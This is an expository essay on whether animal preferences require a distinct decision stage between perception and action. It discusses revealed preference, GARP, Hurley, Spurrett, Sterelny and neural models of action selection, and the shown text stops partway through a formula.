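# Whether preferences need a separate decision stage between perception and action

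## Preferences, rankings and the sense-decide-act picture

A preference is roughly whatever makes an agent take one option over another. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have usually described an agent as perceiving its situation, consulting a preference ranking of its options, and then moving. Roboticists call this sequence sense-decide-act. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that deciding is a separate step. They suspect that an animal weighs its options in many places at once, while it is still looking and after it has begun to move.

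In the serial model, perception, decision and action are separate stages that run in that order. A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty, standing midway between food and water, would choose between them as follows. Its senses register the food, the water and the state of its own body. A decision stage assigns a value to each option (a high one for water, if the mouse is very thirsty) and compares them. It sends the higher-valued option to the motor system as an instruction, and the mouse runs to it. After a few mouthfuls the mouse's needs have changed, and the sequence starts again.

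In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, mice chose freely and repeatedly between food and water at equal distances. They kept to one reward for a whole bout, then switched at partly random moments. Under the simplest serial rule, "always go for whatever is worth more now", a mouse that was about equally hungry and thirsty would switch after each mouthful. But a serial model whose decision stage has some inertia and noise would also produce bouts, so the mice's choices are poor evidence of how many stages lie between perception and action.

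### Three senses of preference

Does the mouse prefer water? That depends on the meaning of the word, and at least three meanings are in circulation.

Some economists hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choice, so that economics could do without claims about mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists have not followed him that far. Clarke, in *Preferences and positivist methodology in economics*, nonetheless argues that one can respectably treat talk of preferences as shorthand for choices without accepting the more doubtful parts of positivism. *What Are Preferences?*, from the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, describes a related but more elaborate approach by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who derived an agent's preferences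 and subjective probabilities together from patterns in its actions. On the simpler version, the mouse prefers water if it reliably goes to it.

In ordinary speech and in most of philosophy, a preference is a person's comparative judgement, such as Ann's liking the mountains better than the sea. A person can have such a preference without having a choice to make. For example, people have preferences about which ticket wins a lottery, even though nobody gets to choose the winner.

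In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2018) uses "preference" in a more modest sense. His preferences are sub-personal, meaning that they belong to processes inside the agent rather than to the agent as a whole. A brain circuit, for example, does not want anything, but its activity may rise and fall with what an action is likely to bring. A preference in this sense is an internal state that carries the expected value of an action, given the state of the world and of the body, and that helps determine which action happens. It need not be conscious or play any part in deliberation. Spurrett recommends thinking of rats and insects rather than people. An animal might also have preferences for only some of its choices, ranking its foods finely but switching between feeding and hiding without ranking them.

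The sea slug shows how much these senses of preference can differ. It eats nearly any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but it does not eat its own eggs while it is laying them. Judged by its choices, it prefers not to eat them. It leaves them alone because it releases a hormone during egg-laying that inhibits feeding. As Spurrett points out, nothing in the slug represents the eggs as having a low value, so in his sense it has no preference.

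The question of whether preferences need a separate decision stage applies mainly to preferences in this sub-personal sense, as internal states that carry value. Such a state operates at a particular place and time in an animal, so we can ask whether it comes between perception and action. We can't sensibly ask this about a pattern in choices, because the pattern has no location inside the animal.

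### Rankings, utility and the GARP test

A preference ranking orders options from better to worse, with ties allowed. The notation $A \succeq B$ means "A is at least as good as B". The ranking is complete if, for any two options, $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$. It is transitive if $A \succeq C$ whenever $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$.

Real agents' preferences can fail to be complete or transitive. Someone may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which leaves their ranking incomplete. The standard warning against intransitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, and a dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She accepts each swap and ends up with A again, having paid thirty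 cents.

Utility is a number assigned to an option so that better options get higher numbers. If the set of options is finite, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such numbers exist. When only their order matters, 3, 2, 1 works as well as 100, 7, 1. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to construct utilities in which the size of the gaps is also meaningful. An animal choosing between a small chance of a big meal and a guaranteed drink needs something like this, because a ranking of outcomes alone does not determine a ranking of gambles.

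Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computing in which an agent improves its behaviour through trial, error and numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation ("when very dry, go to the water nine times in ten"). A value function estimates the future reward from a state or an action. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett holds that a policy ranks the available actions from better to worse, and so does what preferences do. That seems too strong, because a policy can be a lookup table that lists one action per situation. Such a table doesn't rank the other actions, and it need not assign a value to the listed one.

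Economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) to test whether a set of choices could have come from a single ranking. It applies to bundles of goods that an agent chooses within a budget. If the agent takes bundle A when it could have afforded B, the choice reveals A to be at least as good as B. If B would have cost strictly less than A, the choice reveals A to be strictly better, assuming more is better, because the agent could have had B and something extra. GARP rules out circles by requiring that, if a chain of choices reveals A to be at least as good as B, the agent never takes B when A would have cost strictly less.

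Suppose a mouse can press a lever ten times a day. On Monday a pellet requires two presses and a sip of water requires one. The mouse chooses four pellets and two sips, which uses all ten presses. Two pellets and four sips would have required only eight, so the choice reveals that the mouse strictly prefers Monday's bundle. On Tuesday a pellet requires one press and a sip requires two. The mouse now chooses two pellets and four sips, again using ten presses, although Monday's bundle would have required only eight. Each bundle is now revealed to be strictly better than the other. This violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and no utility function on which more is better can fit both days. Conversely, a theorem that goes back to the economist Sydney Afriat shows that if a finite set of choices satisfies GARP, some such utility function fits it.

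The test works only if the ranking doesn't change. A mouse that was hungrier on Monday and thirstier on Tuesday would fail, even though its behavior is normal. Passing doesn't show that a mouse has a single ranking in one place either, because a mouse with twenty local valuations that happen to agree would also pass.

### Hurley's classical sandwich

The philosopher Susan Hurley nicknamed the serial model the classical sandwich. In *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, she explains the name. The world affects the mind through perception, the mind affects the world through action, and cognition is the filling between these two slices. *Self emerges from the myths*, a Times Higher Education review of her book *Consciousness in Action*, gives an example that shows how natural the picture is. A ball comes through a window, and someone ducks, then boxes the ears of the boy standing there with a cricket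 bat. The sights and the sound of glass are the input, the ducking and the blow are the output, and cognition happens in between. In *Perception, cognition, action*, Nanay finds classic statements of the view in Jerry Fodor, Donald Davidson and John Searle, and a possible ancestor in David Hume. In the view's usual philosophical form, perception produces beliefs, and beliefs together with desires produce actions.

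In *Perception and action*, Hurley (2001) raised two objections to the sense-decide-act picture. One is that causation doesn't run only from perception through thought to action. When a mouse turns its head and brings food into view, what it now sees guides its next step. There are also loops inside the nervous system, since the brain can use copies of its own motor commands to predict what the senses are about to receive. Output therefore shapes input as much as the reverse, and the cycle has no obvious first step.

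Hurley also objects that the traditional view treats perception and action as mere means to each other. On that view, an animal looks in order to act well and moves in order to see better. Hurley thought the tie was closer, so that nothing could perceive without the capacity to act, or act without the capacity to perceive. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, a reconstruction of her view, describes the kinds of case she drew on. In one, a person with a paralysed eye sees movement, and the suggested explanation is the copy of the motor command rather than any change in the light. According to the paper, such cases do not establish her stronger conclusion by themselves. That seems right, because two things can keep causing each other indefinitely without either being part of what the other is.

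Either assumption can be rejected without the other. Hurley says behaviourists kept the one-way causation and gave up the means-to-an-end relation, while ecological psychologists, who study how animals perceive opportunities for action in their surroundings, did the reverse. She rejected both assumptions.

Only the complaint about causation has much bearing on where preferences operate, and it has less than it first appears to, because a loop can include a decision stage. Every step the mouse takes might change its view, and every new view might still go to the same comparator, which picks an option and triggers the next step. Hurley's alternative replaces the stages with layers that each link sensing to moving, but she claimed only that such layers could do significant parts of the work of central cognition.

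A theory can reject the "sandwich" picture, in which a separate decision stage sits between perception and action, and still keep preferences. Nanay describes two alternatives. In the first, which he names after the Rochester Garbage Plate, a heap of meat, eggs and fries, perception and action are so entangled that no internal representation mediates between them. In the second, which he calls haute cuisine, perception, cognition and action all remain, and each influences the others. Spurrett's view is much closer to the second. He keeps internal states that carry value, and disputes only where they are located and when they operate.

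### Three separate denials

Spurrett writes that what preferences do "does not depend on clear segregation of input and output", or on decision processes that run in series. In real organisms, he thinks, preferences are probably "pervasive and interleaved" in everything from the sense organs to the muscles, and a "single, central register" of them is implausible. He argues from evolution and from facts about how brains are built. He mentions affordance competition as a promising way for brains to manage this, though his claim does not depend on it. Affordance competition is the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's hypothesis that several possible actions take shape in parallel and compete.

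One working example, whether an animal, a machine or a model, is enough to show that preferences can work without a separate decision stage. Showing that animals' preferences actually work this way requires evidence from animals. People who argue for the first claim can easily come to believe the second without that evidence.

The claim also bundles together three denials, and evidence against one of the things denied need not count against the other two.

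First, input and output are not cleanly divided. If cells in the mouse's visual system respond more strongly to the water because the mouse is thirsty, valuation has already started inside perception. The mouse could still see (with a bias towards water), decide and run in strict order.

Spurrett's denial of serial order is about timing. *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task* gives the example of a hurried customer at a bakery counter who starts to reach before settling on a pastry, and whose hand takes a crooked path while the customer is still choosing between donuts and croissants. The action begins before the decision is over. Yet the customer may be drawing on a single store of preferences throughout, and the machinery for seeing may be quite separate from that for reaching.

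The central register is a single store of preferences that the agent consults before each action. Spurrett suggests that attention would work faster with a rough local copy of the preferences than if it had to "consult head office". Copies can disagree, as in his example of an abstinent addict whose attention still goes to things that predict the drug. But an agent could have several registers and still be serial, looking up one store when foraging and another when fleeing, and finishing each decision before it moves.

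*Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats discrete stages and one-way causal order as separate assumptions. In its example, a diner reading a menu makes dozens of eye movements, each of which selects one target among many, so selection is already happening before the apparent stages of deliberating and pointing. A defender of the serial model could fairly reply that the model was about the choice of a meal, not the choice of where to look next. The strength of the example depends on whether the same values drive both choices.

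### What each kind of evidence could settle

An evolutionary argument can make it likely that selection would favour preferences with no single location, given their demands on the organism and their benefits, but it cannot show that any particular species has them. A formal model that chooses well without a decision stage shows that such choice is possible. Formal models can also show that two quite different arrangements produce the same choices, in which case no record of choices can distinguish them. Bacteria and worms show how little machinery choice requires. But the simpler the machinery, the harder it is to say that any part of it carries a value, which is also the difficulty with the sea slug.

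Brain recordings can show where activity varies with the value of an option, which bears on the division between input and output and on the central register. But it is hard to infer from such recordings whether the brain has a central register, as the experiment with the hungry and thirsty mice shows. The researchers found traces of the animal's current goal distributed over many neurons, which seems to count against a central register, yet their mathematical model of the same data has a single global need state that drifts with noise. Widespread traces would appear if many parts of the brain each did some valuing, but also if they all received a signal of a single quantity. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to change the activity in one place and see what happens to the choice.

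When people revise a choice in mid-reach, they provide direct evidence about whether deciding and acting happen in serial order, but little evidence about whether there is a central register. *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* makes clear that if subjects can act only after a stimulus appears, the experiment itself imposes the serial order, so its results can't count against it. In robots and trained networks, an engineer can inspect and cut any connection, and so can find out whether a given machine has a central register. A machine that works without a central register shows that this is possible, but mice may still work differently.

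## The evolutionary argument for preferences spread through the whole system

Cognition uses energy, so a biologist can ask what any part of it does for an animal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's general answer, the environmental complexity thesis, is that cognition lets an organism cope with a world that varies in ways that matter to it. A reed warbler, for example, does better if it can tell its own eggs from a cuckoo's. Spurrett applies the thesis to preferences but adds that an animal's own body is also complicated and hard to control. He thinks preferences exist because they let an animal select actions efficiently, which means getting more of what it needs while using fewer resources.

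He argues first that efficient selection is difficult. A mouse that goes to the stream gets water, but it uses energy and time, risks meeting an owl, and gives up whatever else it could have been doing. A trip to a seed patch has different risks and a different benefit, and all of these amounts change as the mouse gets thirstier or the light fades.

The body adds another difficulty, because the same muscles have competing uses. To show why, Spurrett imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with one appendage for drinking, another for putting food in its mouth and another for scratching its head. It would soon run out of places to attach them, and it would have to carry many parts it rarely used. Real animals instead use the same limbs for many jobs. A dog can't walk and scratch with the same leg at once, so something has to determine which it does.

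Preferences could help with both difficulties. Suppose internal states attach values to the available actions, so that dehydration raises the value of going to the stream and the sight of an owl raises the value of running. Whatever process selects actions can then favour those with higher values. An animal gains an advantage by doing the better thing more often than it otherwise would, so the process need not pick the best action every time. Natural selection could set the values, so the animal would not have to learn them.

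The values have to be in a common currency, a single scale for comparing different kinds of losses and gains. Calories can't be that scale, because an animal is sometimes short of water or time rather than energy. Spurrett gives the example of grocery shoppers, who are more likely to be short of time than money if they aren't poor. He concludes that the scale must be something more abstract, namely utility.

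This conclusion is about the scale and leaves open how many parts of the system use it. Two circuits in a mouse could value actions on one scale without drawing on a central register, just as two shops can price their goods in euros without sharing a price list.

Spurrett claims only that preferences *can* make selection efficient. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover went further. They let rats choose between a lever that delivered electrical stimulation to the brain's reward circuits and one that delivered sugar solution, and sometimes one lever delivered both. The rats' switching between levers tracked what they would give up by staying. Shizgal and Conover concluded that such orderly choice requires a single dimension of utility inside the animal. Spurrett's weaker claim is easier to defend but predicts less. If another mechanism could allocate the rat's time equally well, the difficulty of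 the problem would be a reason to expect some solution, but not necessarily preferences.

### When preferences should evolve

After considering objections, Spurrett arrives at two conditions. One is about where preferences are useful. They make selection efficient for body parts that have alternative uses, in environments that are not "transparent". An environment is transparent if the animal can learn what it needs to know from simple, reliable cues. A car's airbag meets neither requirement. It has a single use, and one accelerometer signal is enough to trigger it, so it would gain nothing from comparing values.

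The other condition for selection to favour preferences is that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and evolution can produce them by modifying what the animal already has. This applies to nearly any trait, so the argument's predictions depend mostly on the condition about alternative uses and unreliable cues. Spurrett does not estimate the benefits and drawbacks for any species, but he points out that insects, crustaceans and cephalopods can learn from reward, which he takes as a sign that they have preferences.

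### Sterelny's honest signals and fixed drives

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that most animals can manage without preferences. Spurrett (2015) reconstructs his reasoning in *The Natural History of Desire*. Sterelny starts with simple detection systems, such as the hair cells on a cockroach's head, which respond to a gust of air and set the cockroach running. These systems work as long as the cue is reliable, but other animals often make cues unreliable. For example, some predatory fireflies attract prey by copying the prey's mating flashes. Sterelny thinks such deception helps explain why some animals evolved belief-like states, which combine several sources of information and can guide more than one behaviour.

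Sterelny thinks an animal's organs have nothing to gain by deceiving one another, because they succeed or fail together, so selection should make the signals of bodily need clearer over time. Thirst can therefore be a drive that reliably registers a lack of water and prompts drinking. If thirst and fear prompt incompatible behaviours, a built-in hierarchy can determine which takes priority. On this view, a preference about drinks would add little to the sensation of thirst. Sterelny accepts that humans and their close ancestors have preferences, and perhaps a few other species do too, but he thinks even humans have them incompletely.

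This disagreement is partly about the word "preference". Sterelny's preferences represent goals in the outside world and make it possible to plan how to reach them, whereas Spurrett's only carry the value of an action. If the strength of a drive represents how urgent a need is and helps determine what the animal does, Spurrett accepts that the drive functions roughly as a preference. They still disagree about the fixed hierarchy, in which one behaviour overrides another without any comparison of their values.

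Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that there is a sharp line between drives and preferences. Sterelny had pointed to sparrows that find food at a risky-looking site and call other sparrows to join them. Hunger and fear both seem to affect what the birds do, whereas in a pure contest of drives the stronger would take over completely. Papineau replies that one motive needs to override the other only when they require incompatible behaviours. An animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time can do both, and he would expect this of all animals. If he is right, a mixture of motives in an animal's behaviour is poor evidence for a common currency, because two drives can both affect behaviour without being weighed against each other.

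### Are needs easy to read?

Spurrett first replies to Sterelny that internal needs are harder to track than they seem. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Salt receptors respond partly to the sodium already in the body, so their signals are ambiguous. Temperature receptors are spread unevenly over the skin. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The body has to combine many such signals before it can respond to being cold.

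Spurrett also questions the harmony that Sterelny assumes. He notes that even the genes within one individual can have conflicting interests, and that any large animal hosts other organisms, some of them hostile.

These examples count against the claim that needs are transparent, but they don't show that preferences are involved. A heating system can average the readings of twenty thermometers without assigning a value to anything. Sterelny could accept that drives require some complicated signal processing and still keep his hierarchy.

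He finds it harder to answer Spurrett's point that an animal with perfect information about its needs would still face the problem of how to meet them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one can drink or eat, since nearly all food contains some water. Each option has its own costs and risks, and these differ enormously in importance, since an animal can survive being slightly hungry many times but can't survive being eaten. Spurrett compares this to chess, in which both players can see the whole board and still find it hard to know what to do.

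### Modes, hierarchies and the slug's missed meal

A defender of fixed hierarchies can simplify the problem by dividing an animal's life into modes, such as foraging, defending territory and competing for mates. In each mode, the animal ignores most of its other options. Spurrett agrees that many animals seem to do this, but he thinks preferences would still be useful within each mode. A brooding herring gull, for example, favours some eggs over others depending on their size, shape, position, colour and texture.

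The animal also has to switch modes at the right time. Very hungry animals often take risks while foraging that well-fed ones avoid, so hunger and danger both seem to affect when they leave. Preferences could control the switch, but a simpler mechanism might do it too. For example, the animal could flee whenever danger passed a threshold that rose with hunger. Spurrett himself says that this kind of sensitivity doesn't establish that a single system of preferences covers everything the animal does.

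He objects that a strictly fixed hierarchy rules out worthwhile trade-offs. It behaves like what philosophers call a lexical ordering, in which even the smallest amount of one good outranks any amount of another. A mouse that ranked safety above water in this way would leave the stream at the faintest trace of an owl, even if it was nearly dead from thirst.

The sea slug that doesn't eat its own eggs is a case of priority without valuation. A hormone blocks all feeding while it lays eggs, not just feeding on the eggs. Spurrett points out in *Affording Affordances* that a slug that lays its eggs beside food will therefore miss the meal. The rats that traded brain stimulation against sugar were more flexible, because they could weigh one reward against another.

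The slug may still be better off with its fixed hierarchy. If it spends little of its life laying eggs, and seldom lays them next to food, the missed meals might reduce its fitness less than the extra circuitry it would need to tell its own eggs from other food and weigh the difference. By Spurrett's own conditions, selection would then keep the hormone. His objection shows that fixed hierarchies always have some disadvantage, but not that it is large enough to make preferences worth having, so Sterelny could still be right about many simple animals.

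### Three limits on good design

If only efficiency mattered, Spurrett's argument would imply that animals value every available action consistently. Real animals don't, and he gives three kinds of reasons why, all about how evolution can build a brain.

Nerve cells can transmit only a limited range of signals, so they tend to encode differences from a shifting baseline instead of absolute amounts, a form of efficient coding. Cells in the retina, for example, respond relative to the recent average brightness. If the brain encodes values in the same way, adding several poor options to a choice could shrink the represented difference between the good ones, making the animal worse at telling them apart. A similar compression of delays might explain why animals change their minds about waiting for a larger reward without learning anything new about it.

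Animals also save effort by grouping options together, which is called chunking. A mouse might first choose between foraging and resting, and consider particular foods only if it chooses foraging, so it never compares resting with each kind of seed. Some behaviours may involve no comparison at all. A newborn mammal's first movements towards milk are a plausible example, because there is nothing else it could usefully do. An animal that worked this way would have a set of partial rankings with gaps between them.

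The third reason, distributed and embodied processing, is the one that leads Spurrett to interleaved preferences. He concedes that everything he has said about efficiency appears consistent with preferences forming a distinct stage between sensation and action, but he rejects that picture because of how real brains are built. They do many things in parallel and don't strictly separate sensory processes from motor ones. Their codes are often incomplete and work only because the body and its surroundings supply the rest. Many of their processes are also quick and rough, and exchange little information with other systems.

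A brain like this seems poorly suited to a central register that every possible action has to pass through. Spurrett thinks it more plausible that valuation starts early, while the brain is still picking out cues and forming possible actions, and that several systems duplicate parts of the valuation.

### The final common path

Spreading valuation in this way doesn't get rid of bottlenecks, and Spurrett defends some of them. The most important is the final common path, which the physiologist Charles Sherrington described in 1906. It is the last point in the nervous system where competition between incompatible uses of the same muscles can be resolved. An eye can't turn up and down at once, for example, so the nervous system has to settle on one movement before signals reach the eye muscles.

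Spurrett argues against a tradition in robotics that goes back to Rodney Brooks, who built robots that worked without detailed internal models. People in this tradition tend to see any convergence in a control system as a design mistake, because a machine that must use a detailed model before every movement will be slow. Spurrett answers that "Not all bottlenecks are bad." A preference can be much simpler than a model of the world. It might be just a difference in activity between two circuits that already control two movements, and recordings from monkeys' eye-movement circuits suggest that it sometimes is.

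Brooks also argued that a robot doesn't need an internal copy of the world because it can look at the world instead. This doesn't work very well for preferences, because a mouse can see where the water is but not how much a drink would be worth to it now.

Like a separate decision stage, a final common path sits between the senses and the muscles, and a contest ends there. But Spurrett warns against assuming that the whole body has a single, strict point where such contests end. A final common path is defined relative to particular movements. Simple, automatic connections can relax the triceps when the biceps contracts, whereas tying a shoelace without falling over requires coordinating most of the body at a higher level. So an animal has many such points, at different levels, and some may be spread over several parts of the brain.

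The final common path is also weaker evidence about preferences than it might seem. Spurrett grants that fixed reflexes or a lookup table could settle the contests there without values. If values do settle them, those values could come from anywhere. A central register could send its valuations to every final common path in the body, and the contests would look the same.

### From having values to spreading them out

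The efficiency argument gives animals a reason to represent values, but not to distribute them. If anything, it favours keeping them together, because a single consistent set of values would prevent conflicts like that of Spurrett's abstinent addict, whose attention still goes to signs of the drug. The case for distributing values depends entirely on the further premise about how brains are built.

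That premise supports some of his conclusions better than others. If brains don't strictly separate sensory from motor processes, there is no clean division between input and output. But neither the lack of that division nor parallel processing rules out a central register. And a motor code that relies on the springiness of an arm need not carry any value.

The best reason to expect local valuation is that local copies are fast, which Spurrett mentions only in a footnote about attention. One could develop this into an evolutionary argument that selection should favour local copies where delay harms the animal more than occasional disagreement between copies does. A mouse must decide quickly whether to look towards a rustle in the grass, but it can take longer to choose a nest site. We should therefore expect local valuation for urgent choices and more central valuation for slow ones. This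 argument supports less than Spurrett's suggestion that preferences are interleaved in all processes from the senses to the muscles, which he presents as the likelier arrangement but doesn't claim to have proved.

### Could preferences have come before beliefs?

In later work, Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before belief-like states, even though beliefs and desires usually seem to need each other. For example, wanting a biscuit won't send anyone to the pantry unless they believe there are biscuits in it. But an invention can be useful before its usual counterpart exists. Spurrett notes that someone patented a way of storing food in tin cans more than forty years before there was a general-purpose can opener.

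His main evidence is that some reinforcement-learning programs work by comparing the reward they get with the reward they predicted, without a model of how one situation leads to another. He calls these programs "a kind of existence proof" that preferences can be useful without beliefs. He admits that they get a lot of help. A chess program of this kind is given the position of every piece, so it never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking at a board. Most such programs also don't have a body to control.

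To make the argument more biologically realistic, Spurrett returns to the final common path. Any animal whose limbs have several uses needs some way to prevent conflicting movements, whether or not it can model the world. Preferences could have begun as a refinement of that machinery that made the choice of movement depend on the likely return. He finds some support for this in dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Dopamine also modulates movement in nematode worms, which he describes as apparently incapable of reinforcement learning. This would make sense if reward systems developed out of older systems for controlling movement.

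Spurrett argues that responding to a cue is not enough for a belief-like state, which must also be able to affect what the animal does when the cue is absent. This is a reply to the possible objection that an animal can't value going to the water unless it represents that there is water ahead, which would already be a simple belief.

Much depends on this definition. Papineau proposes a different test, under which a state is belief-like if it leads to different behaviours when combined with different motives. For example, the sight of a fruit tree might lead an animal to rest in the shade when it is hot and to climb when it is hungry. If the same representation of the tree guides both behaviours, it passes Papineau's test, even if it disappears as soon as the animal looks away. On his definition, a preference system that made flexible use of what the animal saw would already involve belief-like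 states, so preferences and belief-like states might well have evolved together. But an animal that responded separately to the shade and to the fruit could still have preferences without belief-like states. Frogs seem to work somewhat like this, with different visual pathways for catching prey and for avoiding obstacles.

Spurrett claims only that the preferences-first order is possible and fits what we know about evolution. He finds the opposite order unpromising, because a model of the world that had no effect on behaviour would not help an animal survive. He takes more seriously the possibility that beliefs and preferences developed from single states that did both jobs, such as registering a fly and prompting a snap at it. But an animal with several of these states would still need a way to settle which one controlled its limbs, and preferences could help with that too.

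If preferences can work without beliefs, then the usual philosophical version of the serial model, in which beliefs and desires combine to produce an action, does not hold for every agent with preferences. This does not rule out a serial order of stages, because an animal with no beliefs could still register a cue, compare the values of its possible actions and only then start to move.

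## Formal models that choose with and without a separate decision stage

Representation theorems, the best-known mathematical results about preference, describe the pattern of an agent's choices, not the process that produces them. So they can't show whether an agent could choose well without a separate decision stage.

### What representation theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, some utility function describes them. The proof is short for a finite set of options. Suppose a mouse ranks water above food and food above rest. Each option's utility is the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. Water gets 3, food gets 2 and rest gets 1. Completeness ensures that every pair of options can be compared for this count. Transitivity ensures that a better option never gets a lower number, because water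 beats everything that food beats.

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern covers gambles and needs two more conditions. One is independence: if the mouse prefers water to food, it also prefers a coin toss between water and rest to a coin toss between food and rest. The other is continuity, which implies that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as any outcome in the middle. This gives a way to measure utility. Set water at 1 and nothing at 0. If the mouse is indifferent between a certain seed and a 70% chance of water, the seed has a utility of 0.7. The mouse's choices among gambles then maximise expected utility,

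$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$.

The premises of these theorems are only about choices or rankings. The theorist works out the 3, 2 and 1 from what the mouse chose, and nothing in the mouse has to correspond to them. As with the GARP test, agents with quite different internal workings get the same utility function if they make the same choices. This is why economists often say only that an agent chooses *as if* it maximised utility. It is also one reason an agent's rewards are hard to infer from its behaviour.

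How consistently an animal chooses therefore doesn't establish whether it has preferences in Spurrett's sense. A mouse might value every option precisely and still choose erratically because its motor system is noisy.

### Food or water, worked out two ways

Suppose a mouse's hunger is 0.8 and its thirst is 0.5. It gets a weak cue for food and a strong cue for water, but the water is harder to reach. A simple way to value each option is to multiply the need by the strength of its cue and subtract the cost. The rule and numbers are invented for illustration.

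| | Need | Cue | Need × cue | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

A central agent sends all six numbers to one place, works out 0.30 for food and 0.25 for water, and picks food before it starts to move.

An interleaved agent never brings the six numbers together. Hunger amplifies the signal from the food sensor, which comes out at 0.40, and thirst amplifies the signal from the water sensor, which comes out at 0.45. Each signal excites a group of motor cells that drives movement towards that target. The costs act on the motor cells, and reduce their inputs to 0.30 and 0.25. The two groups also inhibit each other. If $F$ and $W$ are their levels of activity, $I_F$ and $I_W$ their inputs, and $k$ the strength of the inhibition, then

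$$\tau\frac{dF}{dt} = -F + \max(0,\; I_F - kW), \qquad \tau\frac{dW}{dt} = -W + \max(0,\; I_W - kF).$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the cells respond. If $k$ is 0.9, the food cells settle at 0.30 and inhibit the water cells by 0.27, more than the water cells' input of 0.25. The water cells stop firing, and the mouse goes to the food, as the central agent did.

Suppose the cost signals arrive late. At first the inputs are 0.40 for food and 0.45 for water. The water cells settle at 0.45 and inhibit the food cells by 0.405, just enough to silence them, so the mouse sets off towards the water. When the cost signals arrive, the activity of the water cells drops towards 0.25, where they inhibit the food cells by only 0.225. The food cells recover and silence the water cells, and the mouse turns round.

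Whether the mouse turns toward the food depends on the strength of the inhibition, $k$. If $k$ is 1.3, the water cells still inhibit the food cells by 0.325 after the costs arrive, which is more than the food cells' input of 0.30, so the mouse carries on to the water. It would have gone to the food if the costs had arrived on time. An interleaved agent therefore matches a central one only under some conditions, and a utility function of needs, cues and costs alone would not describe all its choices.

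The example shows that an agent can act on sensible values without a central register, and can start acting before it has finished valuing its options. It doesn't show that turning round is a sign of interleaved processing, because a central agent that recalculated every moment would also set off towards the water while it had no information about costs, and turn when the information came. A central agent would behave differently only if it waited for all the numbers or never reconsidered.

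A defender of the serial model could also say that the mutual inhibition is the decision stage, and that the interleaved agent only does some of the arithmetic earlier. This is partly right, because the competition happens in a particular place and the behaviour depends on its outcome. But the cells that compete also drive the movement, so they don't pass on a finished decision, and they keep competing while the mouse runs. The interleaved agent has a last comparison, which is a final common path in Sherrington's sense, but it has no decision stage that finishes before the movement begins.

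The example is also very small. If every action inhibits every other, twenty actions need 380 connections, whereas a central comparator needs only forty, one in and one out for each action. A shared pool of inhibitory cells would need equally few, but it would also bring the strengths of all the actions together in one place. An animal with many possible actions might therefore benefit from a central mechanism for selecting among them, even if it valued them elsewhere.

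### Cisek's model of specifying and selecting a reach

An animal reaching for an object has to choose which object and plan the details of the movement. Cisek (2006) points out in *Integrated Neural Processes for Defining Potential Actions and Deciding between Them* that theorists had mostly treated these as separate problems. His computer model solves both with the same populations of cells.

Each cell in such a population has a preferred direction and is most active when a reach in roughly that direction is possible. A target on the left produces a bump of activity among the cells that prefer left, and two targets produce two bumps. Cells with similar preferred directions excite each other and cells with different ones inhibit each other, so the bumps compete. The position of a bump specifies a movement, and its height reflects how strongly the evidence favours that movement.

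If a cue then indicates that the left target is correct, extra input raises the left bump, which suppresses the other. The surviving bump already encodes the direction of the reach, so no further planning step is needed to turn "left target" into a direction. When two targets are close together, their bumps can merge and the model reaches for a point between them, which would be an odd error if selection came first.

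Cisek's model is a working alternative to deciding first and planning afterwards. It is less informative about where preferences are located, because the input that biases the competition between actions comes from outside the population of cells in which they compete, from cells modelled on the prefrontal cortex. That input could come from either a central register or many local valuations, as with any final common path.

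### Adding rewards and effort

Christopoulos, Bonaiuto and Andersen (2015), in *A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection*, built a similar model that includes values. In its central field, simulated cells plan movements in different directions. Other fields excite these cells with signals about where the targets are, what the task requires and how much reward to expect in each direction. Another field inhibits them in proportion to the effort each movement would take. The model is close to the interleaved mouse, since expected reward strengthens a motor plan and effort weakens it within the circuit that controls the movement.

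When a planning cell's activity passes a threshold, it activates a controller that computes a movement in that cell's direction. The final movement is a weighted mixture of the active controllers' outputs. The researchers simulated a task with two possible targets, in which a cue showed the correct one only after the hand had started moving. Each of the two targets produced weaker activity than a target presented alone, and the simulated hand moved between them before turning towards the cued one.

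Christopoulos and Schrater (2015), in *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency*, explain why a mixture of controllers is useful. One might try to write a single cost function for reaching either of two targets by adding the squared distance to each. But the sum is smallest halfway between them, where the hand gets neither. They instead give each target its own controller and weight it by its *relative desirability*. Leaving out some detail, the desirability of going for target $j$ is

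$$D_j = \frac{e^{-C_j/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{-C_i/\lambda}} \times P(r_j > r_i \text{ for every other } i),$$

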